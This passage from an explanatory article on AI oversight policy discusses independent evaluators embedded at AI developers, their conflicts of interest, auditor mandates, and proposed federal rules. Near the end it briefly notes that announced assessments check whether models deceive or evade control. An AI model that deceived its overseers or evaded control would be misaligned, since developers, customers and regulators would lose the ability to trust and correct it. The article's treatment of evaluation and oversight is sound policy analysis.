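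An evaluator that refuses payment may still want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details, so Transluce could lose that work if it writes a harsh report. Charnock and colleagues mention that contracts could let developers withdraw from an assessment before publication. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company withdraw after seeing a bad result.

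Charnock and colleagues compare AI evaluators with people who inspect banks and company accounts. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year after supervising a bank before taking paid work from it. Senior auditors face a similar one-year bar on taking senior financial jobs at a client. OpenAI's programme also includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they don't give AI evaluators the legal right of entry that bank examiners have. AI evaluators can enter a company only if it invites them.

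The comparison also shows why developers hesitate. Inspectors might overhear trade secrets unrelated to their assignment, and their notes may end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. Charnock and colleagues worry that if assessments stay voluntary, companies that agree to them will take on legal risks that other companies avoid by refusing. For developers, this is one of the better arguments for making assessments compulsory.

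Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that developers give a reason whenever they refuse a request. They want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Serious problems would go to the company's board and, if the board failed to act, to the government. Few organisations are qualified to do this work. IAPS has warned that Apollo, METR and the American government's testers lacked the time and access for rigorous tests, and embedded work takes up more of their staff.

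### From invitations to required audits

The White House has also set a deadline for AI companies to hire outside auditors. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

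The commitments come from the voluntary White House Accord of September. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal, under the heading "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair because an audit means little if the company can hire any auditor and choose the standard.

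Some rules go further than the accord. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety-framework rules. The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators. A compliance audit can show that a company followed its safety plan without showing that the plan was good enough, which is closer to what METR and Apollo are trying to find out.

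In November, Amodei proposed federal rules that would cover both. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. The concern has some basis, because large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones. However, a legal right of entry for evaluators would also bind Anthropic, which could no longer refuse them.

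### What a customer gains

The screening firm could never send its own staff to inspect OpenAI's monitoring system or training runs. A published assessment gives it a specialist's judgment, and the firm can check who paid, what the evaluator saw and what the company removed. The firm may also benefit without reading the assessment, since the developer can fix the faults that evaluators find.

The firm will learn little about its hiring tool from the assessments announced so far. They examine whether models deceive or evade control, but not whether they reject good applicants or favour men. Even if Apollo reported no problems, the firm would still have to investigate for itself the gap in invitation rates that it found in its own data.

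It would also be unable to match the version assessed to the one answering its requests, a problem Abraham and Bucknall found in developers' own safety reports. With access to both the test records and the serving system, an embedded evaluator might be able to check whether OpenAI had deployed the weights that were tested, and to publish an identifier for customers to compare. None of the four assignments, as announced, includes that check.
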